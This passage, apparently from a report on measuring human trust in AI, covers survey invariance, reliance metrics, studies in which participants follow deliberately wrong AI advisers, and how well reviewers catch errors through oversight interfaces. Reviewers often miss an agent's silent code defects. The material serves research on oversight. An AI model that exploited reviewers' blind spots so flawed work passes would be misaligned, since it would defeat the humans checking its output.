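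Many comparisons do not test whether the items work the same way in each group. Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, compared attitudes to AI and ChatGPT, not trust, among 112 people in Germany and 117 in Serbia. They concluded from differences in average scores that Germans are more positive. They did not run this test, and samples of this size would hardly have allowed it. Germans may well be more positive, but differences in wording or in how people use the response scale could also have produced the differences in average scores.

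### Response styles

A *response style* is a habit of using a scale in a particular way, regardless of the question. Some people tend to agree with any statement, some prefer the ends of the scale, and others stay near the middle. These habits distort comparisons between countries if they are more common in one country than in another.

Taiwanese participants in the military survey may have had a habit of agreeing with statements. They tended to agree both that Taiwan should do everything it can, including using military force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states (5.31 out of 7) and that military force is never justified (5.48). Americans averaged 5.01 and 3.70 on the corresponding statements. Other explanations are possible, since some Taiwanese may dislike force and still want to defend their country, and the translation may also have played a part.

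An invariance test can miss a habit of choosing higher answers. If people in one country answer every item 0.3 points higher out of habit, all the items shift together, as they would if trust were higher. The model with equal intercepts still fits, and the researchers report a difference in trust that does not exist.

Scales with both positive and negative items offer some protection against a habit of giving high ratings. On the Jian scale, a habit that adds 0.3 points to every answer raises both the trust score and the distrust score by 0.3, so researchers should suspect such a habit when a country scores higher on both. The total score, which reverses the five distrust items, rises by only (7 × 0.3 − 5 × 0.3) / 12 = 0.05 points. A scale with only positive items, such as the S-TIAS, offers no such protection.

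On a seven-point scale, people who prefer the ends give a good assistant a 7 where others would give it a 6, and a bad one a 1 instead of a 2. In a country where this habit is common, people seem to trust good systems more and bad systems less than people elsewhere do. A researcher could mistake this for better-calibrated trust.

Some researchers subtract each person's average score on many unrelated questions from their trust score. This removes the effect of a habit of choosing high numbers, but also of any real tendency to view things favorably. Comparing several ratings from the same people is often simpler. Zhang and colleagues found that participants in both countries trusted AI less than family and close friends but more than strangers. A habit of choosing high numbers would raise all these ratings, so their order is better evidence than a comparison of the Chinese and American ratings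 of AI.

### Remedies when scalar invariance fails

**Partial invariance.** Researchers can let the intercepts of the problematic items differ between countries and use the other items to compare trust. In the invented example, they would free the intercepts of the three mistranslated items and find no difference on the remaining nine. They would then have to compare the trust levels that the model estimates, or averages of the nine good items, because the ordinary 12-item average still contains the translation error.

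This method requires knowing which items are faulty. The answers show that three items follow a different pattern from the other nine, but not which group is at fault. The data would look the same if users in B really trusted the assistant more, by enough to raise each answer by 0.8 points, but a poor translation of the other nine items hid the difference. Researchers usually assume that most items are sound, but checking the translation of each item is a better way to decide.

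Freeing items one by one is impractical with dozens of countries. Alignment instead estimates all the loadings and intercepts separately for each country, then sets the countries' averages so that most items work almost identically everywhere and a few differ a lot. It therefore also assumes that most items are comparable across countries.

Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, tried both partial invariance and alignment on a survey of trust in scientists, not AI, with 69,534 participants in 68 countries and regions. The 12-item scale had metric but not scalar invariance. The partial invariance model produced no solution, and alignment worked for only two of the scale's four dimensions, benevolence and openness. On the aligned scores, 62 of the 68 changed rank, by up to 15 places.

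Most of this change did not come from alignment. The same number of countries changed rank when Yang and Ma averaged the items for benevolence and openness without aligning them. Alignment then moved 36 countries, typically by one place. The overall order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between the original and the aligned scores. A reader could still trust that one country is near the top and another near the bottom, but not that a country is 20th rather than 23rd.

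**Anchoring vignettes.** Participants can also rate a fictional assistant whose short description is the same in every country. In an invented example, this assistant answers nine questions in ten correctly and admits when it is unsure. Users in country A give it 5.0 for trust and their own assistant 4.6, while users in country B give 5.2 and 4.8. Both groups rate their own assistant 0.4 points lower than the fictional one, so the difference between 4.6 and 4.8 probably comes from how they use the scale.

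Vignettes can correct for a response style that affects every item, which partial invariance and alignment cannot do. But they work only if people in both countries imagine the same assistant from the description and judge it by the same standard they use for their own assistant. A translator can distort a vignette as easily as an item. Vignettes also make the questionnaire longer.

Social scientists disagree about how much this matters. As Yang and Ma explain, Welzel and colleagues consider the problem overstated and argue that comparisons can be valid even when equivalence is imperfect. Meuleman and colleagues reply that unequal items can distort averages, rankings and relations with other variables in ways that are hard to tell from real differences. The effect on a comparison depends partly on the size of the gap. An error of 0.2 points could explain the whole gap between the company's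 two countries, but not a gap of 1.5 points. Researchers can show how much the suspicious items affect a comparison by reporting it with and without them.

### Age, gender, expertise and repeated measurement

The same equation applies to groups within one country. A hospital might find that its IT staff rate a diagnostic assistant lower for integrity than its nurses do. If the IT staff take "integrity" to mean that nobody has tampered with the data, and the nurses take it to mean honesty, the two averages measure different things, just as they would if a translation had changed the word's meaning.

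Gender is the easiest of these groupings to test, because most samples include many men and women. The HAITS and the PT-LLM-8 were both invariant across gender. These results don't show whether either scale is invariant between experts and beginners, who may differ much more in what they know about AI.

Age deserves more attention, partly because many samples cover a narrow age range. Participants averaged 22 and 25 years old in the two samples for the Chinese Jian scale, and 52 in the Japanese study of attitudes. Older and younger people may think of different systems when they read "AI". Naming the system in every item reduces this risk. Researchers who compare countries should also recruit people of similar ages, or they may mistake a generational difference for a cultural one.

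Comparing the same people's scores over time also requires invariance. Suppose Ben gives his assistant a 6 for reliability in January and a 5 in June. He may trust it less, or he may still leave the same tasks to it but have a higher standard for "reliable" after trying a better assistant. To test invariance over time, researchers treat each occasion like a group. They also let each item's errors correlate across occasions, since a person who misreads an item in January may misread it again in June.

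In an experiment where a company randomly decides which users see explanations of an AI system's answers, the two groups start out similar, but the explanations can still change what an item means. Users who see them may rate the explanations when they read "The system is dependable", while the others rate only the answers. If the company has several hundred users in each group, it can test the items for invariance between the two versions. With fewer users, it can compare the groups item by item and ask some people in each what they had in mind when they answered.

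## Checking scores against what people do

A trust questionnaire's scores may be a poor guide to how people use an AI system, even if the questionnaire has a clear factor structure and works the same way in every country. To check this, researchers have to record behaviour as well as answers. Their results depend a good deal on which behaviour they record, because common measures of reliance can conflict even for the same person.

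### Ways to measure reliance

In an invented example, Priya sorts 20 customer complaints by urgency. For each one, she records her own answer, sees an AI assistant's answer and then gives a final answer. Her final answers match the assistant's on 16 complaints, so her *agreement* is 80%. She had already chosen the same answer as the assistant on 12 of these. They initially disagreed on the other 8 complaints, and she switched to its answer on 4, so her *switch rate* is 50%. Agreement makes her look more reliant on the assistant than the switch rate does because it includes the 12 complaints on which they already agreed.

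When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If Priya expects a repair to cost €400, the assistant's estimate is €600, and she settles on €450, the weight is 50 / 200 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully.

Other studies record *delegation* (handing a task to the system) or *checking* (such as opening the evidence behind an answer). Factors other than trust also affect all these measures.

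| Measure | What researchers record | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How often final decisions match the advice | How often people would have given the same answer anyway |
| Switching | How often people adopt the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | How sure they were of their own answer |
| Weight of advice | How far an estimate moves towards the advice | How far the advice is from the first estimate |
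| Delegation | How often, or for how long, people hand over a task | Workload and the type of task |
| Checking | How often people look at the evidence or watch the system | Spare time, and how easy it is to check |

The names of these measures are as unreliable as the names of trust scales. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) explains that in research on warning systems, "compliance" means acting on an alarm and "reliance" means accepting that all is well when there is no alarm. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) uses "compliance" for switching automation on after a prompt and "reliance" for the share of time it stays on. Readers who compare correlations from different papers should first check what behavior each one measured.

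### The average correlation

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and "dependence", its term for using automation or agreeing with it. The average correlation between the two across people was quite low. In an earlier version of the review, Patton puts it at 0.15, based on 25 correlations from ten papers. A correlation of 0.15 means that trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in behaviour, and that about 55% of people with above-average trust also rely on the system more than average, compared with 45% of those with below-average trust.

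The individual correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71, but the extremes come from very small studies. The 0.71 comes from six people, a sample too small for even a correlation of 0.8 to be statistically significant. The two largest entries, with 360 people each, have correlations of 0.30 for a system that automated less of a task and 0.09 for one that automated more.

Trust seems somewhat more closely related to checking. Three correlations between trust and how much people watched the automation average −0.31, so people who trusted it more tended to watch it less. The correlations come from just two studies, with 35 and 6 participants. In another study, people had to click to see more information, and those who trusted the automation more tended to click more often (0.35). Patton left this study out of the −0.31 average because clicking and reading take more effort than glancing.

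A change in trust can indicate a change in use even when the correlation between the two across people is low. Suppose a better version of an assistant raises everyone's trust by one point and everyone's use by ten percentage points. Within each version, the people with the highest trust may use the assistant no more than anyone else, so the correlation is zero. A company that took the higher trust scores as a sign of greater use would still be right.

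Patton and Wickens examined this kind of change separately, in experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Greater reliability increased both trust and dependence, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. A company that makes its assistant more accurate can therefore expect both trust scores and use to rise, but use to rise less than the scores suggest. Whether the same ratio holds for a change in tone or an added explanation is unknown.

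### Health advice, flight tasks and fact-checking

The study of AI health advice by Kopka and colleagues is useful because it tested several questionnaires against the same behaviour, reliance on the AI. The researchers measured reliance by whether participants switched to the AI's recommendation after first choosing a different kind of care. Of the 385 participants, 146 had made a different first choice and so could switch.

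| Questionnaire | What it asks about | Correlation with switching | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAIGHA, trust items | This piece of advice | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |
| Jian scale | The system | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| TAIGHA, distrust items | This piece of advice | −0.19 | −0.34 to −0.02 |
| Propensity to trust | Technology in general | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.23 |

The more closely the trust items matched the decision, the better they predicted it. TAIGHA clearly predicted it better than the propensity questionnaire did, but its advantage over the Jian scale is less certain. A standard test for comparing two correlations from the same people gives a p-value of about 0.09 for the difference between TAIGHA and the Jian scale, assuming the two scales were as closely related in this subgroup as in the whole sample.

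The evidence that the scores predict behavior is also weaker because participants decided first and rated their trust afterwards. Someone who has just taken an AI's advice may report feeling comfortable with it partly to justify that choice, which would raise the correlation.

The distrust items predicted switching less well than the trust items did, so this study does not support the idea that distrust predicts reliance better than trust does. But participants could not take the precautions that distrust is supposed to encourage, such as looking up the symptoms elsewhere.

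Ranes and colleagues found no relation between trust scores and behaviour. Seventeen US Army aviators completed four trials of about five minutes each, tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications at the same time. They could hand any of these tasks to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. They completed a propensity questionnaire beforehand and the Jian scale after each trial. Neither score predicted how long they used automation, whether they switched it on themselves or whether they did so when prompted.

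The task mattered much more. The aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they reported a higher workload.

Seventeen people are too few to rule out a moderate relation. A study of that size has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 between people, and repeating the trials only partly makes up for the small sample. The aviators also used the 90% reliable automation about as much as the 70% reliable automation. If a real difference in reliability did not change their behaviour during these short trials, that behaviour would have been hard to predict from any trust questionnaire.

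The largest recent correlation, a puzzling one, comes from *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 208 people judged eight claims with the help of a fact-checking AI. For each claim, they chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research. One group saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, another saw explanations of its verdict, and a third saw no real explanation. Afterwards, everyone completed a ten-item trust questionnaire.

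Across all participants, trust correlated at 0.425 with how often people used the AI's verdict, but the paper also reports negative correlations of −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35 within the three groups. Pooling groups can turn negative correlations positive only if the groups that trust the AI more also use it much more. Here the groups hardly differed, with average trust ranging from 32.0 to 33.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, and use of the verdict from 52% to 58%. The four correlations therefore cannot all be correct.

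The negative figures probably belong to another result in the same paper. Trust correlated at −0.29 with how often people said they had used the evidence, and the three puzzling values average −0.29. If the researchers mistakenly attached these values to the wrong behaviour, the results are consistent, because people who trusted the AI more accepted its verdicts more often and reported using the evidence less often. Until the researchers confirm this, the 0.425 is usable only with caution, and the negative values are not sound evidence that trust reduces reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints the study, so it does not provide a second result.

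### Trust reported before the decision

If people rate their trust after using a system, researchers can't tell whether trust led to reliance or the other way round. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, avoided this problem by following people through 30 decisions. Lay participants answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Participants gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them with the task.

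The researchers compared each rating with the next decision in which the person and the AI disagreed at first. They report a strong correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times.

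This is better evidence than a questionnaire at the end, since a later decision cannot have caused an earlier rating. The questions also covered the same system and task as the behaviour measure, and participants earned a small bonus for each correct decision. However, the percentages compare decisions rather than people. They may reflect both that some doctors trust the AI more throughout and that each doctor's trust rises and falls with the AI's recent performance. Both effects would help predict the next decision, but only the second would show that a doctor's behaviour changes when her trust does.

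### An assistant that people rated as unreliable and still followed

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to an assistant's track record. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a large language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the correct answer, an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer, and a "mixed" one argued for the correct answer twice and the wrong answer twice. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant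 switched to the assistant's answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. At the end, they rated how likely they would be to follow the assistant's recommendations in a real situation. Ratings averaged 4.1 out of 7 for the helpful assistant, 3.9 for the mixed one and 2.5 for the unhelpful one. Yet 61% of the people with the unhelpful assistant adopted its answer in the last conversation, after seeing it give four wrong answers in a row.

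The paper's abstract gives a much lower figure, 21%, for an unhelpful assistant with feedback. That figure comes from the third experiment, which used a different kind of final question. In the first experiment, the last conversation covered a question that participants had been least sure about, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have changed their answer by chance. In the third, it covered the question that each participant had most confidently answered correctly, and only about 3% would have changed their answer by chance.

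| Experiment | Final question | Feedback | Followed the helpful assistant | Followed the unhelpful assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Least sure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | Least sure | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Confidently correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | Confidently correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Following the unhelpful assistant was not always a mistake, because in the first experiment the assistant argued for the correct answer in the last conversation with about half of the participants. People also gave their ratings after the last decision and its feedback, so the ratings could not have influenced that decision. The three assistants ranked in the same order by rating and by behaviour, since people followed the helpful one 95% of the time, the mixed one 80% and the unhelpful one 61%. A company that compared these assistants by their ratings would therefore have picked the right one, but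 it would have been wrong to conclude from a rating of 2.5 that people would ignore the assistant's advice.

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference to whether people followed it in the last conversation, though their ratings did reflect some differences. In the second experiment, 128 students rated how often the assistant had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7, and gave the helpful assistant 3.0 and the other two 4.0. Jones and colleagues conclude that where judgements and behaviour differed, judgements were generally more sensitive to the quality of the advice.

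The evidence for this conclusion is uneven. In the second experiment, ratings on the question closest to trust, about following the adviser in a real situation, did not clearly differ between the assistants (4.5 for the helpful one and 3.9 for the others). In the third experiment, people without feedback rated the unhelpful assistant as less persuasive and more deceptive, but their estimates of how often it had been wrong did not reflect its record. The comparison is also unequal, because people could base their ratings on five conversations, while the behaviour was a single choice.

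In the first four conversations, which covered questions that people felt sure about, people followed bad advice less often than good advice. When the assistant disagreed with them in the second experiment, they adopted the helpful assistant's answer 83% of the time and the unhelpful assistant's answer 53% of the time. They resisted some wrong answers but did not later treat the unhelpful assistant as a worse adviser.

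The fourth experiment compared a language model with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. In the last conversation, people followed a helpful model 90% of the time and a mixed one 55%, and they rated the models' reliability 5.4 and 4.0. They noticed that mixed human advisers were wrong more often than helpful ones, but followed the helpful and mixed advisers about equally often (51% and 45%). Evidently, knowing that an adviser makes mistakes is not enough to change whether people follow it.

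Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and each experiment lasted only five conversations. People who stand to lose money, or who use an assistant for months, may respond differently to its errors.

### Why the correlations are low

Workload is one reason, because a person with too much to do may hand over a task to a system she doubts, as the aviators seem to have done when they followed more prompts under pressure. In one experiment that Patton reviewed, people watched the automation less as their workload grew, even though they also trusted it less, which alone would have predicted more watching.

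Self-confidence also matters. Suppose two employees both give an assistant 5 out of 7 for trust, but one rates her own ability 6 and the other rates hers 3. The second has much more reason to use the assistant. In Patton's experiments, which involved a simulated warehouse and detecting hostile ships, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. The conversations with language models show a similar effect. Jones and colleagues estimated that a model had an 82% chance of talking someone out of a correct answer if she was 50% sure of it, but a 60% chance if she was 90% sure.

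People also judge the specific advice they are given. In the fact-checking study, they accepted 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its incorrect ones. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, a conversation changed people's answers 42% of the time, while a one-line hint did so 17% of the time. The quality of an argument can outweigh how much or how little someone trusts the system.

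Correlations also shrink when the people in a study are too similar. If everyone has used the same good assistant for a week, few of them will have low trust in it. A correlation of 0.5 in a varied population falls to about 0.28 in a group whose trust scores vary half as much. The same problem arises when people's behaviour varies too little. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, about 90% of people followed the advice, which left little variation for a trust score to predict.

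Many studies compare a general attitude with a single act. Someone's trust in technology may slightly affect hundreds of her decisions without determining whether she sees a doctor about a rash. The health-advice results fit this explanation, because the questionnaire about technology in general predicted almost nothing and the one about the specific advice predicted the most.

Finally, random error weakens every correlation. Psychometricians call this *attenuation* and describe it with a formula:

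observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the behaviour measure)

The reliability of a behaviour measure is how consistently it would distinguish the same people if they made a different set of decisions. Suppose that trust and reliance truly correlate at 0.5, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and the behaviour measure only 0.4. The study would then find

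0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

Improving the questionnaire would hardly help, because even a perfectly reliable one would give an observed correlation of only 0.32. Recording four times as many comparable decisions would raise the reliability of the behaviour measure to about 0.73 and the observed correlation to 0.40. Researchers who want to know whether trust predicts reliance should therefore collect more decisions before adding questions.

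The formula can also estimate the true correlation from the observed one, but the result depends on a reliability that researchers often don't know. In the health-advice study, the trust items had an alpha of 0.94 and correlated at 0.35 with switching. The true correlation is about 0.81 if the reliability of one switch is 0.2, 0.57 if it is 0.4, and 0.40 if it is 0.8. Researchers can't tell from this study which value is right, because each person made only one such decision.

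Random error alone is unlikely to explain the average correlation of 0.15 in Patton's review. With the reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 from the example, an observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true one of 0.25. For a true correlation of 0.5 to appear as 0.15, the behaviour measures would need a reliability of only 0.1.

### Does weak prediction invalidate the questionnaires?

Companies and regulators usually care about trust because they want to know whether people will use a system or accept its mistakes. The case against the questionnaires is that scores that do not predict this are of little use to them. Kopka and colleagues required a correlation with reliance above 0.30 as evidence of criterion validity. Trust on the TAIGHA scale meets that standard, but the Jian scale, at 0.24, does not. Ranes and colleagues conclude from their study of aviators that questionnaires alone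 are not enough to predict the use of automation.

The usual reply is that trust is an attitude, as Lee and See define it, and only one influence on reliance. If a deadline leads the bookkeeper from the earlier example to approve invoices she doubts, she should score low on an accurate trust questionnaire. A questionnaire that predicted reliance almost perfectly under such conditions would probably be measuring deadline pressure as well as trust. On this view, trust scores may correlate weakly with reliance because other things also influence reliance, even if the questionnaire is sound.

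Researchers cannot simply replace the questionnaire with behaviour either. Patton criticises studies that use dependence as a measure of trust, because the two are weakly related. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate people's trust from their interactions with the AI but could not accurately identify when trust was high or low, so asking people provided information that their behaviour did not.

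This reply treats a high correlation as support for a questionnaire and a low one as a sign only that behaviour has other causes, so no evidence could count against the questionnaire. Its defenders need to specify in advance when trust should predict reliance. Reasonable conditions are that people can choose freely, have enough time, have something to lose and make many decisions, and that the questionnaire concerns the same system and task. Researchers should also account for self-confidence. If a questionnaire still predicts almost nothing under these conditions, it becomes hard to defend the claim that it measures trust in that system.

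None of the studies above meets all of these conditions. *Adjust for Trust* comes closest, and it found a strong relation, which favours the reply. But it used a single rating after each decision, so it is better evidence for asking people about their trust than for any particular questionnaire.

The two sides are partly arguing about different uses of a score. Weak correlations with behaviour rule out using the Jian scale to predict how much an individual will rely on a system, but the scale could still measure an attitude.

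A company that wants to test whether trust scores predict reliance on its own assistant would need about 85 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30, or about 350 if the correlation were 0.15, as in Patton's review. It should ask about trust and self-confidence before the decisions, record each person's own answer before showing the advice, and calculate the correlation separately for employees who see explanations and those who don't.

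## Evaluating AI assistants and oversight interfaces

Even a trust score that predicted reliance perfectly would not show whether an AI assistant helps its users. Suppose a new design leads people to accept the assistant's answer on ten questions where they would otherwise have kept their own. If the assistant is right on nine of the ten and the person on one, the design prevents nine mistakes and causes one. If the assistant is right on only two and the person on the other eight, the design prevents two mistakes and causes eight. Trust scores could rise by the same amount in both cases.

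This matters even more for an oversight interface, a display through which a person reviews, approves or corrects what an AI system does. Its purpose is to help the reviewer catch the system's errors, and a reviewer who trusts every output will not catch them.

When trust scores drop, reliance may not drop as much. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies, most of which measured attitudes or adoption. In the one experiment that exposed people to AI errors, trust ratings fell more than reliance did.

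### Two rates that separate good reliance from bad

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates that are now common. Calculating them requires the answer the person gave before seeing the AI's advice. Both rates exclude cases in which that answer and the advice are both right or both wrong.

relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switches to the AI's right answer / all cases in which the person is first wrong and the AI is right

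relative self-reliance = cases in which the person keeps her right answer / all cases in which the person is first right and the AI is wrong

In the earlier invented example, Priya and her assistant disagreed about 8 of 20 complaints, and she switched to its answer on 4. Suppose the assistant was right about 5 of the 8 and Priya was right about the other 3, and that she switched on 3 of the complaints the assistant had right and 1 that she had right. Her relative AI reliance is then 60% and her relative self-reliance is 67%. A colleague with the same initial answers who switched on 1 of the complaints the assistant had right and all 3 of the others would score 20% and 0%. Both have a switch rate of 50%, but Priya ends up right about 5 of the 8 complaints and her colleague about 1.

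Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are not very informative on their own, because someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

Researchers have not settled on which of these rates to report. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance. Thirteen reported over-reliance, usually defined as how often people give the wrong answer after wrong advice, and 16 reported accuracy. Twenty asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice. The choice between over-reliance and relative self-reliance can completely change the conclusion, as data from a study of dermatologists show.

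### Dermatologists and an AI that was wrong five times

For *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) recruited 223 dermatologists, mostly through the German professional association. For each of 24 images of skin lesions, the dermatologists marked a point on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", then saw the AI's rating and could revise their answer. The researchers described the AI as 80% accurate and made it wrong on 5 of the 24 images, placed at random in the sequence.

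| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 139 | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | 487 | 82 |
| Right | Right | 2,847 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 543 |

The dermatologists switched to the AI's correct answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases where they were initially wrong and the AI was right, a relative AI reliance of 10%. They kept their own correct answer in 487 of the 569 cases where the AI was wrong, a relative self-reliance of 86%. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65% with the AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 79% of the time.

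The usual measure of over-reliance makes the dermatologists look more deferential to the AI than they were. The AI gave wrong advice in 1,115 cases, and the dermatologist's final answer was wrong in 625 of them, or 56%. But in 543 of those 625 cases, the dermatologist had been wrong before seeing the advice. The dermatologist switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only the other 82. A hospital that read the 56% as deference might add warnings about trusting the AI, which would make its doctors ignore even more good advice.

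Küper and colleagues counted any answer between 41 and 60 on the 100-point scale as incorrect, so some of the first answers they counted as wrong were probably only uncertain. For example, a dermatologist who moved from 55 to 62 on a malignant lesion counts as having corrected a mistake.

The dermatologists also completed a five-item trust questionnaire about this AI. Trust explained 5.8% of the variance in how far they moved towards its advice. Those with higher trust accepted more correct advice and resisted less incorrect advice. (The paper says that trust explained 24.1% of the variance in relative AI reliance and 21% in relative self-reliance, but its test statistics imply about 5.9% and 4.4%. The printed figures match the correlations, 0.24 and 0.21, before squaring.)

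Each additional point of trust on the five-point scale was associated with relative AI reliance about 5 percentage points higher and relative self-reliance about 7 points lower. For the numbers of cases in the table, that means roughly 69 more wrong answers corrected and 40 more right answers changed to wrong ones. If trust caused these differences, more trust would have slightly improved accuracy in this study, because the AI was right in 71% of the cases where only the AI or only the person was right. With the same coefficients, more trust would reduce accuracy if that share were below about 58%. This calculation also counts all mistakes equally, although a missed melanoma is far worse than a needless biopsy.

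### Explanations that people like and explanations that help

The best-known warning against judging an AI tool by its ratings is *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020). At the time, researchers often evaluated explanations by asking people how much they trusted them, or with a *proxy task* in which participants predicted the AI's decision instead of making their own. The study tested both methods with pictures of food. The question was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time and explained its answers with either four pictures of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

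In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 65 people saw its advice with both kinds of explanation and gave their own answer.

| Measure | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the proxy task (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust in the real task (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Accuracy in the real task when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy in the real task when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

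A designer who followed the trust ratings from the real task would have chosen the ingredient list, and users would have missed more of the AI's errors. Ratings from the proxy task happened to be higher for the better tool, but accuracy in that task was 64% with both explanations. Overall accuracy in the real task did not differ significantly either, because the AI was right most of the time, and the difference appeared only when the researchers analysed the AI's errors separately.

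People who saw explanations of either kind trusted the AI more than people who saw none (3.56 against 3.17), and they were also right more often (74% against 68%). Trust ratings were a good guide in this comparison but misleading in another, and a designer could not have told which was which from the ratings alone.

Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to do the real task while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, the opposite of what most participants in the online study preferred. Talking about each decision may have made them examine the explanations more closely. Researchers who want both comments and realistic behaviour should therefore collect them from different participants.

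Newer studies confirm the gap between ratings and performance but don't agree on which explanations are better. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites work in which perceived explainability correlated strongly with trust but only modestly with accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people rated predicted probabilities as clearer than explanations, but there was no statistical evidence that either improved accuracy over showing the AI's answer alone. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance, although examples had helped people catch errors in the food study. A company therefore has to test its own explanations rather than rely on this literature to identify the best kind.

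An overall gain in appropriate reliance can hide the same trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). According to the paper, the gain should not be taken as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

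Attempts to make people more careful with AI often lead them to rely on it too little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic and estimation questions with help from a language model. The experiment tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. A warning that makes people doubt everything will have this effect, because they reject good advice along with bad.

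### Reviewing what an AI has done

A reviewer often has no answer of her own before she sees the AI's output, so the two rates don't apply. The natural substitutes are the *catch rate*, the share of faulty outputs she rejects, and the *false rejection rate*, the share of good outputs she rejects.

In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) measured trust alongside how often clinicians accepted wrong recommendations and rejected correct ones. They showed 68 clinicians, nearly all of them nurses, 21 fictional patients, each with a recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Before being told which ones were wrong, the clinicians trusted them about 0.8 points less than the correct ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half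 of them. They rejected 16% of the correct recommendations, or 13% excluding cases where they ran out of time to answer.

These are averages, so they don't prove that the same nurse doubted a recommendation and accepted it anyway. But a hospital that saw only the trust ratings would conclude that its staff could tell good advice from bad, and might not suspect that they accepted half of the bad advice.

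Agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, are harder to review. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people used it to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong result. The researchers then compared three ways of summarising the agent's work, and people's preferences matched how well they found errors. They liked a flowchart of the agent's steps least and found the fewest errors with it. The summary they liked most, which set out the task's specification, had the highest error-finding rate.

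User confidence was a worse guide to the final design, which lists what the task requires and what the agent has assumed. Twelve people found errors faster with this interface (by 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy hardly improved (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). The sample is too small to estimate any of these effects precisely. Still, an evaluation based on confidence ratings would have counted this misplaced confidence in the interface's favour rather than as a warning.

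A test that uses only obvious errors will overrate an oversight interface. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with an agent that wrote code for them. Some of its programs failed visibly, while others passed the available checks but contained a silent defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident.

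### A worked comparison of two interfaces

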